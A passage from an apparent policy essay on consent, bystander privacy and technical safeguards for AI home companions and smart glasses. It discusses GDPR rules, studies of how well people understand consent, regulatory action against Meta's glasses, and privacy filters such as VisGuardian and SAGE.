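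"Specific" means that the user gets a separate choice for each purpose, such as detecting depression, telling her doctor, or training next year's model. However, *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a study in which participants who had more privacy options felt worse about their choices and regretted them more. A maker that ends up with thirty switches should drop some purposes rather than merge the switches, because merging them would make the consent less specific.

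### Conclusions nobody can list in advance

To give informed consent, the user must at least know who wants her data, what kind of data they want and why, whether the company will use the data for automated decisions, and that she can withdraw her consent. The maker of a depression detector can tell her all this in a few lines. Solove objects that such a notice omits how likely the processing is to harm people, which is what they most need to know. The maker can partly address this by publishing how often the detector is wrong and who might see the result.

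The maker of a general model, however, can describe its incidental inferences only vaguely. A notice that says "We may infer information about your health" is not specific enough. A list of 500 conditions would be more accurate, but hardly anyone would read it. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the transparency paradox. A notice simple enough to understand omits the details that matter, and one that includes them would confuse even experts.

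The companion could wait until the model reaches a conclusion and then ask for permission to use it. By then the model has drawn the inference, and the question may reveal it to the user. Someone asked "May I keep a note about your pregnancy?" might not have known she was pregnant, and this would be a terrible way to find out. Some people also prefer not to know about an illness, especially one they can't treat. The Council of Europe's Oviedo Convention on biomedicine gives people a right to know what others have learned about their health, but also requires respect for a wish not to be told. The companion can respect that wish only if the user expressed it beforehand.

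The maker can therefore get valid consent for the detector, but probably not for everything a general model might notice. The maker would do better to keep the model from using or remembering those other conclusions than to ask for blanket permission.

### What remains after the user withdraws

A user who can turn the detector on by saying "yes" should be able to turn it off by saying "stop". Withdrawing consent applies only to the future, so what the maker did earlier remains lawful.

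Deleting the "low mood" flag is easy, but related data may remain. Because of the flag, the companion may have stored "avoid talking about work", a memory that doesn't mention mood. It may also have used the same weeks of data to calculate her normal sleep. The maker can find and remove this related data only if it has recorded where each piece came from.

Removing her data from a trained model is harder still. If her records helped to train a small depression classifier, the maker can retrain it without them, perhaps once a month for everyone who has withdrawn. Retraining a large general model each time would cost far too much. Ogbogu points to research in which even the best methods of editing such models left recoverable traces of the deleted information. In December 2024, the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so the GDPR may still apply to the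 model. The maker should ask separately for permission to train, and should admit that a later withdrawal might not undo everything.

### What people understand when they agree

In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents of young children to read the privacy policy of a learning website and decide whether to accept it. They randomly assigned each parent one of six versions of the policy, then asked six questions about it. Parents passed if they answered at least five correctly. Those who got plain text spent a median of 10 seconds on it, and 17.4 percent passed. Another group also got a slideshow that held each slide for at least five seconds. They spent a median of 70 seconds, and 41.7 percent passed.

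More explanation did not always help. A version that combined highlighting, simple explanations and enforced pauses had the lowest pass rate on the first attempt, at 14.5 percent. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, only the difference between this version and the slideshow remained statistically significant, so the slideshow's advantage over plain text is uncertain.

In three of the versions, parents could accept the policy whatever their quiz score, and 97.3 percent of the 110 who failed did so. Parents in all six groups also reported in an exit survey whether they had read the full policy and understood it, and 85.4 percent of their answers were positive. The parents were playing a role, and people might read more carefully when their own health is involved. But the quiz only covered what was in the policy, and the companion's user would also have to imagine what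 a model could infer from her data.

Gómez Ortega, Bourgeois and Kortuem (2023), in *What is Sensitive About (Sensitive) Data?*, studied what happens when people see such conclusions. Twenty-two users of Google Assistant donated their voice records, more than 8,000 in total, and 17 of the users agreed to an interview. The researchers played them some of their own recordings, then showed them charts of their habits and discussed what could be inferred. Participants rated each kind of information from −2 (completely sensitive) to +2 (completely not sensitive).

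| What participants considered | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A common request, such as turning on the lights | +0.79 |
| A recording the assistant had made by accident | −0.45 |
| Patterns in many requests | −0.25 |
| Inferences from many requests | −0.58 |

Sixteen of the 17 participants at some point came to see records that had looked harmless as sensitive or intimate. For eight of them, this happened when they saw what the combined records revealed. One participant realized that the times the lights went on and off might reveal when the couple had sex.

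The averages are only a little below zero, and people who volunteer their voice records may worry less about privacy than others. Still, the results suggest that a request for consent should give examples of the conclusions that could be drawn from the data. A phrase like "we process audio and motion data" makes people think of single recordings, which most participants did not mind.

People who wear fitness trackers seem to have a similar blind spot. For *Are Those Steps Worth Your Privacy?*, Velykoivanenko, Niksirat and colleagues (2021) surveyed 227 people who had worn trackers for four months. Participants correctly guessed that heart-rate data could reveal sexual activity, but did not realize that it could also reveal things unrelated to the body. The companion's user might expect her wristband to detect poor sleep without thinking of what else it could reveal about her life.

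### Whether consent is mostly a fiction

Solove's *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013) criticizes what he calls privacy self-management, in which the law gives people rights over their data and leaves them to weigh the benefits and harms. People decide about one disclosure at a time, but the harm often comes from many disclosures together. The consent dilemma is that the obvious remedy, having regulators decide instead, denies people the choice altogether.

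In his 2024 article, Solove goes further and calls most privacy consent a fiction. People get the benefits of agreeing immediately, while the downsides are uncertain and come later. He writes that after more than 25 years of studying privacy, he does not know enough to decide whether to use a home assistant device. He also thinks stricter consent rules can backfire, because a company with a documented opt-in may feel entitled to do more with the data.

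He would accept this "murky consent" but let it authorize very little. A company would have to ask in a way that matches the risk, respect people's reasonable expectations, put their interests before its own and avoid unreasonable risks. If it failed any of these duties, the consent would be invalid.

Some of this criticism applies less to the companion than to websites, because a user who will live with one device for years can spend twenty minutes reading its policy, while nobody can study the policies of thousands of companies. The problem of unforeseen inferences is worse, because the companion senses so much. The duty to respect reasonable expectations would help here. Someone who turned on depression alerts would not expect the maker to use them for advertising, even if the policy mentioned it. The proposal's weakness is its vagueness. Solove wants companies to feel uncertain, but a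 cautious maker might respond by dropping a useful feature, while a reckless one might carry on until somebody sued.

In *Defending Consent in Privacy Law*, Frischmann and Rajtmajer (2026) agree that today's consent is an illusion but want to repair it. They propose that the law recognize consent only if the company has reliable evidence that the person understood the important terms. They argue that this is feasible because companies already use similar checks in online training.

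The experiment with parents, in which both took part, suggests how demanding their standard would be. Only 26 of 48 parents passed, even with the slideshow and a second attempt. Shutting the rest out of a service they depend on would be harsh. For the companion, the standard seems reasonable, since a user who fails can still have the music without the detector.

Consent rules may also help even when users don't read the requests. In *Consent as Friction*, Guggenberger (2024) sees these rules as a source of friction and gives state laws on biometric data as an example. A maker that has to ask separately for each sensitive inference has a reason to draw fewer.

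### What 50 volunteers reveal about 950 others

Even a fully informed user can't control what other people's data reveal about her. Barocas and Nissenbaum call this the "tyranny of the minority." Their example is the US retailer Target, which studied the purchases of customers who had used its baby shower registry. It then searched other customers' records for similar purchases to find those who were probably pregnant.

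Suppose 1,000 people own the companion and its wristband logs their sleep to run an alarm clock. Fifty of them agree to share their sleep records and any diagnosis of depression for research. The maker trains a model on their data and applies it to the sleep records of the other 950. Assume 8 percent of the 950 are depressed and the model has 80 percent sensitivity and 85 percent specificity, as in the earlier worked example.

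| The other 950 users | Depressed | Not depressed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 61 | 131 | 192 |
| Not flagged | 15 | 743 | 758 |
| Total | 76 | 874 | 950 |

The maker now has a depression flag on 192 people who never shared a diagnosis, and 61 of those flags are correct. One person's refusal would change very little. If a volunteer backs out, the maker can still train on the other 49. If someone among the 950 keeps her diagnosis to herself, her chance of being flagged stays the same.

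A model trained on 50 people might well perform worse than this. If the volunteers were typical, only four would be depressed, so the maker would have to recruit patients deliberately. But a sample of 50 is plausible, since at least nine published studies of depression detection used the same 55 people.

The argument is weaker where the law requires consent to the inference itself. Under the GDPR, the maker needs explicit consent from each of the 950 before it runs the model on her data, regardless of what the volunteers agreed to. In California, it does not have to ask first. Even in Europe, a user can't easily find out whether a company has run such a model on her records.

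In *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, Bougiakiotis (2026) proposes abolishing consent but keeping people's other rights over their data. He argues that people who share their data burden others whose interests they haven't considered, so their consent can't justify the burden. He also argues that even rational people will share too much, because each relies on everyone else to protect privacy.

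He is right that the volunteers' consent can't settle whether the maker should build the model. But sharing can help others as well as harm them, and some of the 76 depressed users might be grateful for an early warning. Abolishing consent would also take away the only protection the 950 in Europe have, their ability to refuse.

### Why the user's choice should still count

A user who has had three episodes of depression, and noticed each one too late, may want the companion's warnings even though she knows some will be false alarms. A ban would take away an option she has good reason to choose, and the regulator who wrote it would know nothing about her history. Solove accepts this point despite his criticism, and argues that people need some freedom to choose even when they choose badly.

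Consent also protects users from people who mean well. A doctor, a daughter or the assistant's maker might believe that monitoring is good for the user. If the user's agreement did not matter, they could monitor her even after she refused.

The maker can improve the user's choice by asking at the right time. Requests often arrive when people want to get on with something else, such as on their first evening with a new gadget. The maker could leave the detector off and offer it after a few weeks, on a day when nothing suggests that the user is unwell. It should ask about sharing only when there is something to share, so that she can read the message and see who would receive it. However, each extra request adds to the risk of what the EDPB calls "click fatigue", in which people get so many requests that they stop reading them.

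Consent should also expire. A US law on video records used to require consent each time a company disclosed what someone had watched. Netflix lobbied against this, and Congress changed the law so that a single consent can cover two years. That is a long time for a mood monitor, since the user may forget it is there. Six months would be more sensible, and the monitor would turn itself off if she didn't renew.

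A user can also give instructions in advance. While she is well, she might tell the companion to message her sister if signs of depression last for three weeks. Some psychiatric patients make similar plans for a crisis. Under the GDPR, though, she can't give up her right to withdraw consent. She may withdraw it on a day when depression has convinced her that nobody should know, and the companion would normally have to obey.

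### Limits, loyalty and the norms of the setting

Lemley writes in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World* that privacy scholars are abandoning notice and consent "in droves" because it does so little to protect privacy. They disagree about what should replace it.

Substantive limits apply whether or not the user consents. Maryland's necessity rule is one example, and the proposed right to reasonable inferences would be another. Solove compares such limits to drug and car safety rules, which leave people plenty of choice among products that have passed a basic test. A regulator can check whether a company obeys a limit. But limits, including Maryland's, also restrict people who understand a risk and want to take it.

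A duty of loyalty would require the maker to put the user's interests before its own, including in the many small decisions that no consent form can list. A loyal maker would not advertise to her when she is feeling low, or design the companion so that lonely people find it hard to stop using. In 2019, the legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that a company that earns its money from users' data can't be loyal to both them and its shareholders. The maker might also use loyalty as an excuse to monitor her for her own good. The duty should therefore limit what the maker does with her consent, not replace the need for it.

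Contextual integrity judges whether sharing information is appropriate to the setting. As Ogbogu puts it, a patient may properly tell a doctor about an illness without meaning to tell an employer. Participants in the Google Assistant study made a similar distinction, rating the acceptability of sharing inferences with a partner at 1.67 and with colleagues at 0.44 on a scale from −2 to +2. Under this theory, the companion's "low mood" flag could go to the user's doctor at her request, under medical confidentiality. Giving an insurer the same flag in return for a discount would be inappropriate, even if she had clicked "agree".

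Norms for home robots are still unsettled. In such cases, Nissenbaum proposes comparing a new practice with the closest familiar one, then asking whether the new one serves the purpose of the setting and treats the people in it fairly. A live-in carer who noticed that the user was sleeping badly would probably mention it to her, but would not keep a searchable log for an employer. This comparison gives the maker a decent first answer, though people from different families or cultures may disagree about what a carer should do.

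These approaches work better together than alone. Barocas and Nissenbaum point to medical research, where a patient sees a consent form only after an ethics board has decided the study is worth its risks. The maker could likewise first rule out uses that no user should have to consider, such as selling the flag, and then let her choose among the rest. A duty of loyalty would cover whatever the consent form left open.

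### A request for the companion

The request below is for a version of the companion that uses only the wristband and the user's own speech. The error rates in it come from the worked example, and a real maker would have to use results from its own home test.

> Do you want the companion to look for signs of depression?
>
> This feature is off. The companion costs the same and does everything else if you leave it off.
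>
> If you turn it on, [name of maker] will analyze your sleep, movement and pulse, and how much and how quickly you talk to the companion. From these it will infer whether you may be depressed. For example, three weeks of short nights and fewer conversations could lead to an alert.
>
> It will often be wrong. Out of 100 people who get an alert, about 32 are depressed and 68 are not. It misses about 20 out of every 100 people who are depressed. It can't tell whether you are in danger.
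>
> Only you will see the alerts, in the app on your phone. Anyone who can open the app could see them too, and a court could order us to hand them over. We delete each result after 90 days.
>
> To stop, say "stop checking my mood" or use the switch on the first page of the app. We will then delete the results and anything the companion remembered because of them. Your permission ends after six months unless you renew it.
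>
> I agree that [name of maker] may use these data to infer whether I may be depressed. Yes / No
>
> A separate choice: may we also use your data to improve the detector for other people? If you change your mind, we will stop using your data, but we may not be able to remove everything the detector has already learned from them. Yes / No

The form leaves out permission to contact a doctor or relative, because the companion would ask for that if the need arose. Before turning the detector on, the app could ask the user whether an alert means she is depressed, who can see it, and how to stop the detector. If she gets an answer wrong, the app can explain the point again and leave the detector off until she understands it.

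### When consent is not enough

The maker should not rely on the user's consent alone if any of these is true:

- The law forbids the inference, or permits it only where it is necessary for a service she requested.
- She would lose an unrelated feature, a large discount or someone's goodwill by refusing.
- The maker can't name the conclusion before the companion draws it.
- Nobody has tested the detector on people like her, so the maker can't tell her how often it is wrong.
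- The companion needs data about other people in the home, who have to be considered in their own right.
- The maker, an advertiser or an insurer would profit from the conclusion at her expense.
- Somebody else set up the device, or she is too unwell to weigh the decision.
- She could not undo the consequences, for example after a message to her employer.

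## Protecting household members, guests and passers-by

The companion's user can let it look for signs of depression in her, but she can't consent for her husband, whose late-night phone calls its microphone also picks up. Under the GDPR, consent has to come from the person the data are about. Bystanders, meaning everyone an assistant senses who isn't its user, usually haven't given consent. Barnes & Thornburg's *Smart glasses and privacy wearable surveillance and disclosure issues* similarly argues that Meta's glasses shift the burden of protecting privacy onto coworkers, guests and strangers, who can do little about it.

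Inference makes bystanders' position worse, because a guest who notices a camera still can't tell when the companion has drawn a conclusion about them. That conclusion is also more likely to be wrong than one about the user, since the companion has months of data about its user and perhaps one evening's about a guest.

### Who is responsible for a guest's data

The GDPR does not apply to individuals who process data for a purely personal or household activity. Under this household exemption, the user can show her sister a video of a birthday party without a legal ground. In October 2026, the EDPB explained in its *Statement on Smart glasses* (2026) how far the exemption applies to these devices. The statement is preliminary, and Rijo (2026) points out in *EDPB says smart glasses makers can't rely on wearers* that it neither names nor binds any manufacturer. Most of the EDPB's reasoning also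 applies to a home companion.

The exemption covers a wearer who shares a video only with a relative or friend, or who uses the glasses for translation in private. It no longer applies if she posts the video on a public account or wears the glasses for professional or political purposes. She then becomes a controller, who must inform the people she films.

The EDPB wants regulators to read the household exemption narrowly, as the Court of Justice did in *Ryneš* (2014), where a man's home security camera also filmed the street. Noerr's *Private video recordings made using wearables in public spaces* objects that this case concerned fixed, continuous surveillance, whereas people use smart glasses occasionally and on the move. The law firm also argues that the exemption depends on a private purpose, not on where someone films. These arguments are persuasive for a holiday video but less so for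 the companion, which is fixed and senses continuously, so the user should at least point it away from the street.

The dispute matters little for the maker, because the exemption protects only the user. The GDPR still applies to companies that supply the means of processing. A company that answers a wearer's question by analyzing an image that shows other people can itself be a controller, and the EDPB states that controllers "should not rely on the users' actions" to meet their own duties. A line in the manual asking the user to warn her guests is therefore not enough. That seems especially right for inferences, since the user doesn't know what the model can infer and so can't explain it to her guests.

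The maker then needs a legal ground for processing a guest's data. SmarterArticles' *Smart Glasses Film Strangers* (2026) quotes the EDPB's view that a company will find it difficult to get valid consent from people it has no relationship with, and that consent obtained after a recording is invalid. The EDPB does not rule out legitimate interest, but considers it particularly hard to justify for AI training. Legitimate interest also would not lift the Article 9 prohibition on processing a guest's health data. The maker should therefore assume that it may not infer a bystander's illness or depression unless that person has explicitly agreed.

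The EDPB is mainly concerned with recording. It comes close to addressing inference when it discusses analysing other people's images and warns that combining glasses with face or voice recognition poses a high risk in public spaces. *The connected gaze* (2026), a report the EDPB commissioned from the sociologist Bruna, draws on interviews with seven users and 15 non-users of smart glasses. Bruna found that people use the glasses to watch one another and to collect evidence. *Smart glasses*, a warning from the French regulator CNIL, mentions that the glasses also interpret data in real time.

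Hamburg's data protection authority is stricter with wearers. According to PPC Land's *Hamburg regulator finds Ray-Ban Meta glasses expose bystanders without consent* (2026), the authority holds that a wearer loses the exemption if she leaves Meta's AI training switched on, because other people's data then serve a company's purposes. She and Meta become jointly responsible for that data. This is harsh on someone who never opened the settings, and it gives the companion's maker a good reason to leave training off by default.

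### People who live with the device

A husband or flatmate can at least discuss an embodied AI assistant properly before it arrives. The maker should ask each adult in the household separately, through their own phone, and accept any one adult's refusal, even if the buyer has agreed. Anyone who refuses must not have to avoid shared rooms such as the kitchen.

In *Privacy Communication Patterns for Domestic Robots*, Windl, Leusmann and colleagues (2024) asked 90 people to imagine owning each of 12 assistants. Participants were more concerned about privacy when the assistant was more mobile, on a scale from a stationary device to a robot that could reach every floor, and when it was better able to handle objects. Because they imagined owning the devices, the survey does not measure the concern of a housemate who never wanted one.

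The team then developed 86 ways for a robot to show whether its camera, microphone or internet connection is on, and tested them with 1,720 people. Most did about equally well, so the best choice depends on the situation. Windl and colleagues also cite experts who consider a single notice at purchase inadequate. In an interview study they cite, people assumed a humanoid robot could not see what was behind it. But a housemate who knows the microphone is on still doesn't know whether the companion is timing pasta or assessing his mood.

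One partner can also use the companion to monitor the other. A user might ask whether her husband sounded upset while she was out, or whether he had been drinking. The household exemption may cover her question, but it does not cover the maker that answers it. The companion should decline such questions about other adults.

The simplest protection is to collect less data. A depression detector that used only a wristband would collect little about anyone but the wearer, whereas one that used kitchen audio would record the whole household.

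### Visitors

A friend who comes to dinner learns about the AI companion only when she arrives, if at all, and may think it rude to ask her host to switch it off. A cleaner or paid carer is in an even weaker position, because she would lose the day's wages if she left.

If the companion tells visitors that it is checking for depression, it reveals something sensitive about its user. It could instead say that it analyzes only its user's voice. If that is true, guests have enough information to decide whether to stay in the room.

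The user should also be able to pause the sensors with one touch before she opens the door. The companion could pause automatically when it detects a second voice, which requires counting the speakers but not recognizing them. The maker would lose some data from evenings with guests, and might not learn that its user has started seeing friends again.

### Strangers and the recording light

Among embodied assistants, passers-by mostly encounter smart glasses, and they will encounter more of them. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (Gao, Sui and colleagues, 2026) cites market research in which shipments of glasses without displays grew by 210 percent from 2023 to 2024 and roughly doubled in 2025. *Die Zukunft des Sehens?* (Schmidt, 2026) reports a survey by the German industry association Bitkom in which 43 percent of respondents were interested in wearing smart glasses, but 76 percent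 did not want others to record them with a pair.

A small white light on the frame of Meta's glasses signals to people nearby that they are being recorded. In *EU Privacy Overhaul Could Let Meta Use Smart Glasses Footage*, Soares (2026) reports on a study by HateAid, a German organization that campaigns against online abuse. It found that 61 percent of adults did not recognize the light as a recording signal and 65 percent could not confidently tell smart glasses from ordinary ones. Soares gives neither the sample size nor the method, and the results could depend heavily on whether participants saw a photo, a video or the glasses themselves. An independent replication would also be useful because HateAid wants sales of the glasses stopped.

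In Hamburg's laboratory tests, investigators also found the light practically invisible outdoors or in direct sunlight. The glasses checked only at the start of a video whether the light was covered, so a wearer could cover it a moment later and keep filming. SmarterArticles mentions a hobbyist who charged $60 to disable the light. Meta has since been updating its glasses to switch off the camera if someone tampers with the light.

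The EDPB suggests brighter lights, sounds, spoken commands and frames that look less like ordinary glasses. These would help against secret filming, but they would not necessarily show people when an AI is making inferences about them. The Hamburg authority found that the light on second-generation Ray-Ban Meta glasses stays off while the wearer asks Meta's AI about their surroundings. A stranger who knows what the light means could therefore think the glasses are inactive while a model analyzes her face.

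Face recognition would increase the risk to strangers, because it could attach a name to a conclusion about someone's limp or cough. The Hamburg investigators found database tables for faces in Meta's app, but the tables were empty. In June 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and *WIRED* had reported that a recognition feature was present and that people could trigger it manually. Meta then changed the software.

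### Action against Meta's glasses

According to Soares, the Dutch data protection regulator examined six models and recommended on November 19, 2026 that people hold off on buying camera glasses with AI for everyday use. It also urged venue owners to ban such glasses through their house rules. The advice does not prohibit sales, but three Dutch organizations have asked a court in Amsterdam to prohibit them. Soares describes the hearing and what the organizations want, as does *Meta could face Dutch ban on camera glasses over secret filming* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The table shows the position in early December.

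| Who is acting | Complaint | Latest step |
|---|---|---|
| Consumentenbond, Offlimits and The Firewall, against Meta and the eyewear group EssilorLuxottica (Netherlands) | Secret recording, and use of the recordings to train AI | Hearing on November 26; ruling due by December 24 |
| Federation of German Consumer Organizations, against Ray-Ban and Meta | Ray-Ban did not tell buyers that using the glasses in public can breach privacy law; Meta's advertising is misleading | Suit against Ray-Ban on November 24; separate proceedings against Meta |
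| HateAid, against managers at Meta, Ray-Ban, Oakley and four retailers (Germany) | Sale of a recording device disguised as an everyday object | Criminal complaint in August |

These complaints concern recording, advertising and AI training, not what the glasses can infer about a person's health or mood. *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* (Darroch, 2026) reports that the Dutch claim began with criminal laws against filming people without their consent. Filming is easier to challenge in court than inference because a video is evidence, and bystanders usually can't get evidence of an inference. An activist told Soares that it is already difficult to prove that a company used someone's data for training. Proving that a model once guessed a bystander was pregnant would be even harder.

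A sales ban would also protect people from inferences, because it would keep the cameras away from them. If the Amsterdam court ordered only a better recording light, Meta's AI could go on analyzing strangers.

German authorities disagree about whether the recording light on current smart glasses is good enough. Nicolaus (2026) reports in *Debatte um Smart Glasses* that the Federal Network Agency sees no basis for a ban because people can tell from the light that someone is recording, while Hamburg's data protection authority came to the opposite conclusion. Belgium, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain have asked for a common EU position.

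### Whether existing law is enough

*How Existing Laws Can Address Surveillance Fears About Smart Glasses* (Ambrose, 2026) opposes rules written only for smart glasses. Ambrose, who works for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, argues that phones and even early cameras provoked similar fears. All 50 US states have laws on recording conversations, many dating from the 1960s. New York's courts bar visitors from wearing smart glasses in courtrooms, just as they forbid filming with a phone. Ambrose would ban accessories that block the light showing that the glasses are recording, much as the United States bans radar jammers, and wants Congress to pass a general privacy law.

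This is a good case against banning glasses for what a phone can also do, but it is weaker for inference, because a law against recording may not apply if a model analyzes a live image and saves only its conclusion. The Atlantic Council's *Smart glasses are the blind spot in US privacy law* questions whether American biometric laws would reach face data that never leave a device, since most of these laws are written for data held in a central database. The general privacy law that Ambrose recommends could close both gaps.

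European law is broader, since the GDPR covers a conclusion about a bystander even if nobody keeps the picture. But a bystander can't object to the processing unless she knows about it. Soares adds that the Council's version of the Digital Omnibus drops the Commission's proposal for an unconditional right to object to AI training, so people would have to give reasons and could still be refused.

### What a ban would cost blind users

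Some people use the glasses to help make up for a missing sense, and Meta donated 15,000 pairs to visually impaired adults in Ireland in 2026. *Wer erkannt wird* (2026) recounts a podcast interview with Karina Henseleit, an advisor on disability and participation who has been blind from birth. Her glasses describe her reflection, including any stains on her clothes. She now hesitates over when to wear them because people have become so suspicious of anyone with a pair on.

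The Hamburg authority accepts that a visually impaired wearer's interest in finding her way, identifying objects and taking part in social life may outweigh a bystander's interest in privacy. It insists that each case be judged individually, and notes that a cane, guide dog or armband often makes these wearers recognizable as visually impaired.

The hard case is a blind user who wants to know how a friend is reacting to her news. Sighted people read faces without asking permission, so denying her the same information on principle would be unfair. But the tests of emotion recognition show that models can be wrong, and she can't check a label such as "angry" against her friend's face. The glasses could instead describe what is visible, such as a frown or a smile, and leave the interpretation to her. Under the AI Act, that description would not count as emotion recognition.

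A feature's benefit to blind people does not by itself justify giving it to everyone. According to *Wer erkannt wird*, Meta planned to offer face recognition to blind users first and to the general public later. A regulator could allow it for blind users but forbid the wider release.

### Children

When an online service relies on a child's own consent, the GDPR sets the minimum age at 16 and lets member states lower it to 13. Below that age, a parent has to consent or authorize the child's consent. The companion's maker can ask the user for consent on behalf of the user's daughter, but the parents of the five friends at her birthday party aren't there to be asked.

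Parental consent also does little to protect children from their own parents. A teenager may have good reasons to hide a pregnancy or her sexual orientation from the parents who bought the device. If the companion infers either and tells them, it may cause the harm she fears. Her parents' consent should not authorize such inferences, and if the companion draws one by accident, the maker should not show it to them.

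Children change quickly, so a detector built for adults may mistake a growth spurt or exam week for illness. The maker should leave children out of the depression detector unless it has worked with clinicians to test one for them. Even then, it should ask an older child as well as the parents, and treat the child's refusal as final. The GDPR gives particular weight to erasing data that online services collected from children, and a young adult should be able to delete whatever the companion stored about her childhood.

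### People with dementia

A dementia diagnosis does not by itself take away an adult's right to make decisions. Under England's Mental Capacity Act 2005, for example, others must presume that a person can decide unless it is established that she can't, and must judge her ability separately for each decision. Someone may be unable to manage her savings but able to decide that she doesn't want a camera in her bedroom. If she can't decide, whoever decides for her must act in her best interests and consider less restrictive options.

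A diagnosis does not by itself give a daughter the power to consent for her mother. Even if she has that power, the daughter has interests of her own, such as sleeping better at night or visiting less often. The maker should ask what the mother wanted while she was well and what she seems to want now. If the mother keeps covering the lens or becomes frightened when the companion speaks, the family should take that as a refusal, even if a consent form from last year allows the companion.

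A detector could also mistake the effects of dementia for depression, because dementia can itself disturb sleep, slow speech and cause apathy. A questionnaire about the past two weeks is less reliable for someone who can't remember them. The maker would need a separate test in which clinicians assess depression with methods meant for people with dementia.

### How bystanders could refuse

A passer-by who doesn't want to appear in a recording has to notice the glasses, walk up to the wearer and ask her to delete it. A lawyer at the privacy organization noyb told Soares that people therefore cannot effectively opt out. Engineers have proposed several ways for devices to respect a refusal automatically.

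One way to protect bystanders is to let them wear a visible marker. *Respectful Cameras* (2007), by Jeremy Schiff and colleagues, describes a system that detects colored hats or vests and covers the wearers' faces in the picture, without needing to identify them. But everyone who wants privacy has to wear the marker, and people nearby can see that they want it.

*I-Pic* (2016), by Paarijaat Aditya and colleagues, uses phones instead. A bystander's phone broadcasts her privacy choice over Bluetooth. The camera compares the faces in its picture with encrypted face data from people nearby, and blurs those who have refused. The encryption limits what each side learns about the other, but the system still has to match faces to people.

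Any refusal that depends on recognizing the person requires scanning other people too. Suppose someone wearing smart glasses passes 1,000 people, ten of whom have registered a refusal. To find those ten, the glasses have to measure and compare all 1,000 faces, including those of the 990 people who never registered. The ten also had to provide scans of their own faces to register. In Europe, biometric data used to identify someone fall under Article 9 of the GDPR, so the system might need explicit consent from the people it is meant to protect.

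A signal that switches off every device in a room can protect people without identifying them. It would suit a changing room or a clinic. In a café, though, one person's refusal would also switch off a blind customer's glasses, and a business could use the signal to stop customers from documenting mistreatment.

The maker could also treat every bystander as having refused consent. This is practical for glasses because the wearer is almost never in the picture, so they can blur every face without working out whose it is. The maker would have to filter more than faces, since voices, posture and the medicine on a table can also reveal sensitive information.

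The companion has a harder task because it must distinguish its user from everyone else. Comparing each voice with a stored sample of hers would mean measuring her guests' voices too, if only briefly. It may be better to select speech by the speaker's distance than by identity. The Hamburg investigators found that Meta's glasses responded to the wake phrase almost exclusively when the wearer spoke it, which they attributed to the directional placement of the microphones. A microphone on the user's wristband might likewise favor the nearest speaker without recognizing anyone. If it can't do so reliably in a crowded kitchen, the companion should stop analyzing speech until the guests have gone.

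## Building restraints into the assistant and testing that they hold

The maker can restrain the companion at any point between sensor and action. Restraints near the sensor, such as leaving out the camera, prevent even inferences that nobody has thought of, but they also remove useful features. Restraints near the action, such as an instruction never to mention diabetes, keep those features, but the model can still infer that someone has the disease.

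### A weaker sensor, or none

A software update can't turn on a sensor that the device doesn't have. But a companion without a camera can't read the small print on a packet to a user with poor eyesight, or see that she has fallen.

A less revealing sensor can be a compromise. *(Un)usable Privacy*, by Iravantchi, Emami-Naeini and Sample, reviews 114 works on sensing and privacy. Some devices in these works use heat, vibration or laser ranging instead of a camera. Others filter what an ordinary sensor records. One lets users filter out speech or all sound that people can hear, and another records only the parts of the picture that the user has selected. With a speech filter, the companion could recognize a boiling kettle without recording what the user tells her sister.

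A sensor that records less detail can still be more revealing. A vibration sensor under the mattress takes no pictures, but it gives better evidence of insomnia than a camera in the kitchen does. The maker therefore has to judge each sensor by the conclusions it supports. Iravantchi and colleagues found that engineers in this field often make untested assumptions about what users need, and that researchers who study users often don't check whether their ideas would work in a real device.

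Encryption does not replace these measures. The review mentions a case in which workers labeled images from a robot vacuum, including some of a person on the toilet, to help the robot avoid obstacles. Encryption protected the images in transit, but the workers had permission to see them.

### Hiding objects before a picture leaves the device

If the companion needs a camera, it can cover sensitive objects in a picture before sending it to the cloud. *VisGuardian* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) presents such a filter, built for augmented-reality glasses in the home. A small model detects objects such as documents, screens and people, and covers them all by default. The wearer can then select one object to reveal or hide its whole group, with objects grouped by type, sensitivity or position in the room.

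VisGuardian's detector scored 0.67 on mean average precision, a measure of detection quality from 0 to 1, while three alternatives scored between 0.41 and 0.57. On a HoloLens 2 headset, detection took 14 milliseconds. An hour's use drained 35.0 percent of the battery, compared with 33.3 percent without the model.

Twenty-four people tried the system in a simulated home, where GPT-4o answered their questions from the censored pictures. They took 15.2 seconds on average to set permissions, compared with 18.3 seconds when choosing objects one by one and 20.4 seconds with a privacy slider. Only the difference from the slider was statistically significant. All but one participant revealed sensitive objects when a task required it. A filter like this would therefore work for the insulin pen, which the companion doesn't need to see to plan dinner, but not for a fridge full of sugar-free food, which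 it does need to see.

One participant wanted to hide "objects which could indicate I am not married and lived single." A list of object types can't cover these, because a lone toothbrush, for example, is sensitive only for what it implies. The detector also missed some objects, so participants changed their viewing angle until it found them. The companion's user can't do this because she doesn't see the camera's view.

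Another approach is to alter the numbers a model converts a picture into. *SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits a vision-language model between a pair of Mentra Live glasses and a second device. The glasses convert the picture into tokens, the lists of numbers that the language model takes as input. They then transform the tokens to remove private information, compress them and send them to the second device, so the picture never leaves the glasses. The transformation comes from TGAP, an earlier method by the same team, and SAGE reduces the resources needed to run it.

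| Measurement | No protection | TGAP | SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful questions answered correctly | 59.3% | 60.8% | 52.1% |
| Private attributes recovered | 48.2% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Data sent per picture | 230 KB | 230 KB | 8 KB |
| Processing time on the glasses | – | 16.0 s | 9.7 s |
| Temperature rise on the glasses | – | 8.0 °C | 6.2 °C |

SAGE clearly eases the trade-off between privacy and usefulness, but over a third of the private attributes, such as location or income, can still be recovered. Its small privacy advantage over TGAP comes with a similar proportional loss of useful answers, so the model may simply be receiving less visual information. On a narrower measure, whether the answer contained the private value word for word, disclosure fell from 36.7 to 10.9 percent, which looks much better. Both measures rely on asking the language model for the attribute, and an attacker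 who trained a classifier on the tokens might recover more. Processing also takes a long time for a conversation, because it has to finish before the language model begins its answer.

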